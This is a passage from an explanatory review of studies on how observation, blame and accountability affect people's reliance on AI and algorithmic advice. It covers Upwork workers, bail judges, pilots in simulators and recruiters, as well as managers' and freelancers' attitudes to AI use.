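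Denying AI use did not fully protect people from punishment. Participants destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when someone reported not using the AI, compared with 9.7% when the record showed they hadn't. This small difference suggests that some participants didn't believe the denial.

In both this experiment and the hiring one, people who used AI a lot themselves were more lenient. The penalty may therefore shrink as more people use AI at work. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once using AI is standard practice, colleagues can infer less about a person from it and may respond more to what that person produces with it.

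### Delegating work and taking advice

Most of these studies are about people who let AI do some of their work. If someone is paid to count the pictures in a grid but looks up the number instead, observers may think they haven't earned the money. Niszczota and Grützner found that people who rated AI users as lazier also destroyed more of the AI users' bonuses.

Upwork workers had to choose a category before they saw the AI's suggestion, so following it didn't save them any effort on the first answer. Switching to the AI's suggestion might have made them look unsure or unskilled, but it was not alone a sign of laziness. This fits with the feedback they chose when the company was going to mention their AI use, as fewer wanted praise for effort and more wanted praise for confidence in their judgement.

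There is less evidence of a penalty for taking advice than for delegating work. The most direct evidence is the scores that the Upwork workers gave one another. Weitzner also cites Shaffer and colleagues (2013), in which patients rated doctors who used a computer's recommendations lower than doctors who didn't. In a more recent experiment, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated family doctors as less warm and less competent if their advertisements mentioned using AI. But a doctor who "uses AI" could be taking its advice on a diagnosis or having it write letters, so that result could reflect either kind of penalty.

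People also seem to delegate less when a human will judge the result. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a bonus for the best ones. Half knew a graduate student would grade their captions, and half knew ChatGPT would. The researchers used pasting as a sign of outside help, including help from AI. Participants pasted text for 10.4% of captions when a human was the judge and 20.1% when ChatGPT was.

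The graders saw only the captions, so this experiment did not vary whether anyone could see the outside help. People may have worried that a human would recognise and dislike AI writing, or they may have cared less about impressing ChatGPT. Participants said a high score from a human made them happier than one from ChatGPT. Every group had a judge, so we can't tell whether the human judge discouraged pasting or the AI judge encouraged it.

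The evidence is also weaker than you would expect from the number of captions. Roughly three quarters or more of the pasted captions came from 26 people, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. The difference between the two groups therefore depends heavily on how many of these people happened to be in each.

A recruiter could be penalised for taking an AI's advice or for delegating work to it. A recruiter who reads two applications, chooses an applicant and then defers to the AI is taking advice, while one who accepts the AI's choice without opening either application is delegating. A manager who sees only a log of final choices can't tell which the recruiter did.

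## When being observed raises reliance on AI or makes it more careful

Workers on Upwork followed the AI less when an HR specialist could see how often they did so. A different observer could have the opposite effect. Recruiters whose manager wants them to use the hiring software have a reason to follow it more when the manager is watching. Recruiters who worry about being blamed for a bad hire also have a reason to do this, because they can point out that the software recommended the applicant.

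A manager who approves of AI use may reward a high switch rate regardless of how the hires turn out, whereas protection from blame matters only when a decision goes wrong and somebody notices. The Upwork workers had little need for that protection, because the specialist saw only their overall accuracy and would not ask them to explain a particular wrong answer.

### Recommendations that share the blame

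The best evidence about blame comes from American courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money bail to leave jail before trial. If the judge requires no money and the defendant commits a crime or misses a court date, the public can blame the judge. A defendant who stays in jail can do neither, so nobody can show that detaining them was a mistake.

Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky's bail system in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Court officers scored defendants on a points checklist and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new state law also recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The officers calculated risk as before, so judges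 who already knew the risk level learned nothing about the defendant from the recommendation.

If recommendations influence judges only by telling them about risk, the law should have made no difference to those judges. If recommendations also reduce the blame for a release that goes wrong, judges should have required money less often. In Albright's model, a judge requires no money when:

chance of misconduct × blame for it < chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

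Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct and the judge would suffer 5 units of blame for it, so the expected blame from release is 0.75 units. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and the judge considers jail as bad as 1 unit of blame, so the expected harm from requiring bail is 0.5 units. The judge therefore requires money. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame for misconduct to 3 units, the expected blame from release falls to 0.45 units and the judge requires no money, even though the judge still thinks the defendant is just as risky.

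Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, Albright attributes to the recommendation itself a 30 to 40% increase in release without money bail among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. This is an increase of only five or six percentage points, because judges had rarely released such defendants without money bail.

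The law also raised the rate of release without money bail by about 15 points among people facing minor charges with no risk factors. In these cases, a risk score could add almost no information.

This is good causal evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing what people know about the case, but weaker evidence that it did so by reducing blame. Judges may instead have deferred to the legislature, or followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason. Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright claims more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the other explanations too.

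The Kentucky recommendation also had the authority of state law. A recruiter who blames hiring software for a bad hire has a weaker excuse, especially if the employer has said recruiters are responsible for the final decision.

### Judges facing an election

If following an algorithm protects judges from blame, they should follow it more when the public is paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) looked at bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

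The data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The judges could have followed the algorithm much more closely. Angelova and colleagues report that, over the whole period, the 55 judges released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining.

Comparing judges who faced re-election with judges who didn't gives causal evidence about elections, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. But an election both draws more attention to judges and puts their jobs at risk, and judges might respond to that risk even if no more people were watching than usual.

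It is also unclear whether the judges were relying more on the algorithm. A judge who wants to look tough on crime will detain more high-risk defendants with or without a recommendation. Cases in which the algorithm recommends release are more informative. A judge who has come to trust the algorithm more should follow those recommendations more often too, while one who is mainly avoiding blame should follow them less often.

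*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), an earlier study of bail judges in a large city, found something like the second response. Some judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while out of jail before trial. These were mostly judges whose overrides were less accurate than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that judges may also have expected more public criticism if they released someone who then committed a crime.

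Fear of blame may therefore push people towards whichever decision is easier to defend, and raise reliance only when the algorithm recommends that decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, examines how judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy. A judge who cites a score only to defend a decision already made may appear to have relied on the score when it had no influence.

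Recruiters face similar incentives, because bad hires are easier to notice than mistaken rejections. A recruiter who fears blame may accept the software's rejections but hesitate when it recommends someone with an unusual background. The recruiter's overall switch rate could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how often the software recommends rejecting a candidate and how often it recommends someone with an unusual background.

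The judges followed the algorithm more closely before elections, but this did not clearly improve their decisions. Pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the additional detentions prevented few crimes or missed court dates.

This can be consistent with the 2023 study's finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The study compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people but chooses them differently, whereas judges facing re-election mainly detained more of the people the algorithm considered high-risk. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm by overriding it, so pressure to follow it could also prevent some good decisions.

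### Answering for results, for procedure or for AI use

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean expecting to justify a decision to someone who may judge you for it. A manager could hold a recruiter accountable for how well the hires turned out, how the recruiter reached each decision, or how often the recruiter followed the AI.

A recruiter who is judged on results has a reason to follow good advice and reject bad advice. One who is judged on procedure has a reason to read the file carefully and prepare an explanation. If recruiters are judged on how much they use AI, they have a reason to use it more or less, even if the hires get worse.

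Much of the early research on accountability and automation used flight simulators. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how strong automation bias can be in this setting. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Yet when the aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, students obeyed an average of 3.9 of them, and only one student obeyed none.

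Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that it did not flag, compared with 0.2 among students working without it. They still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces such errors. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite it as evidence that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias in flight simulations. Reducing these errors improves selective reliance, because people make them by trusting the aid when better information is available.

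This is consistent with the Upwork result, because all the Upwork workers were accountable for their results and only some were also accountable for how often they switched to the AI's answer. An employer that sends managers a report with both numbers could get the benefit of the first kind of accountability and the harm of the second.

Holding people accountable for results has not always improved their performance. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making some professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Later analyses looked at whether pilots felt accountable, which the researchers had not assigned. Professional pilots may already feel responsible for a safe flight, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. The same could be true of experienced recruiters.

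In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the worse aid made more errors, but that this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountable students may have checked the worse aid's advice more carefully, or they may have made more errors with the better aid, so the result doesn't by itself show that accountability improved performance.

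There is less evidence about the effect of having to justify how one made a decision. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* studied 40 people who each managed resources with an AI agent, half of whom expected to have to justify their strategy. That half shared more resources with the AI and took more time. Scrutiny made people cooperate more with an AI in this study, although sharing resources with an AI is not the same as taking its advice.

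Kupfer and colleagues asked participants to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. Compared with the group that received only general information, participants who learned about possible errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those who read that they were responsible did not.

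People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, but this may be because more capable participants did both. The instructions about responsibility may have failed because they didn't indicate where the AI might be wrong. They also didn't provide an observer, and telling recruiters that they are responsible is much weaker than telling them that a manager will review their decisions on Friday.

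### Having to justify an estimate

People who must defend a decision may prefer an algorithm's advice because it looks objective. To test this, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked members of the public to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others would report it on a small business loan application, which the researchers expected to create more pressure to justify the number.

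Participants saw photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar properties, and gave a first estimate. They then received a valuation from either a website's algorithm or a human estate agent and gave a final estimate. Some also learned the adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but not perfect. The researchers measured the weight of advice.

When people weren't given an accuracy rate, they relied on the algorithm more if they were reporting the value on a loan application than if they were deciding whether to sell. In another experiment, all participants reported a value, and the algorithm's advantage over the human was larger among those told to aim for objectivity than among those told to aim for accuracy. People may therefore use an algorithm partly to appear impartial.

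Learning the accuracy rate made people rely more on the human adviser, both when deciding whether to sell and when reporting the value. It also made them rely more on the algorithm, but the increase was smaller when they were reporting the value. Aghazadeh and colleagues explain the smaller increase by saying that people under pressure to justify themselves think more critically, and so notice that even a highly accurate algorithm makes mistakes.

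People were randomly assigned to these conditions, so the conditions caused the differences, but pressure to justify the estimate may not be the reason. The purpose of the estimate also differed, since someone applying for a loan has a reason to want a high valuation and someone deciding whether to sell needs a realistic one. A cleaner test would give everyone the same purpose and tell only half of them that they would have to explain their estimate.

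The experiment suggests that the effect of scrutiny on recruiters could depend on what they know about the software. A recruiter who must explain a shortlist to a manager might welcome a score that seems impartial, but rely on it less after learning that it is wrong in one case out of five, because the manager could ask how the recruiter knew it was right this time.

### Managers and clients who want people to use AI

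Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. More than 70% felt positive about AI, and around three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. The managers came from Prolific, whose members tend to be more comfortable with technology than most people.

A two-minute video was enough to weaken their support. The researchers randomly assigned managers to watch a video about AI's effects on productivity, its potential to replace workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. The video about replacing workers lowered managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, perhaps because most managers already believed that AI was useful.

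The survey describes managers' attitudes, while the videos provide causal evidence about managers' stated intentions. Neither measures how managers would judge a recruiter who often follows an AI. But recruiters who see their manager's enthusiasm may expect approval for using AI. If that enthusiasm fades after bad news, their incentive to use AI may weaken too.

An employer could go further and reward AI use directly, which could improve decisions if people were using the AI too little. The recruiter in the earlier example follows the AI in 24 of 40 disagreements, picked at random, and makes 72 correct choices in a hundred. If a bonus for using AI led the recruiter to follow it in 30 disagreements, still picked at random, the recruiter would make 75 correct choices. If the AI were less accurate than the recruiter, the same bonus would lead to worse choices. A bonus for correct choices would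 avoid this problem, but the employer would need to know which choices were correct.

Freelancers' clients also often welcome AI. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. About 81% of the clients encouraged some use of AI, and 39% wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible. Another 14% discouraged it entirely. About 79% of the freelancers used AI, but the most common practice was to disclose this only when a client asked.

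Freelancers who didn't mention their AI use weren't always hiding it, since nearly two thirds thought clients could usually recognise it from the work. Clients were much less sure they could, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of five, and generally preferred freelancers to tell them without being asked. A freelancer who thinks the client already knows has little reason to change their behaviour when disclosure becomes compulsory. For the same reason, an employer that starts logging AI use may see little change among workers who assumed it already did.

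Hwang and colleagues also showed 100 freelancers policies that clients had written. Freelancers were more inclined to volunteer that they had used AI when the policy encouraged its use, whereas clients more often demanded disclosure when their policy discouraged or banned AI. This fits the idea that people are more open about AI use when they expect approval. But the freelancers were reporting what they would do, and the policies differed in other ways, so the survey can't show that encouragement causes openness. Most of this AI use also involved delegating work, such as drafting emails or analysing data, and a client who welcomes that may still want a recruiter to judge applicants independently.
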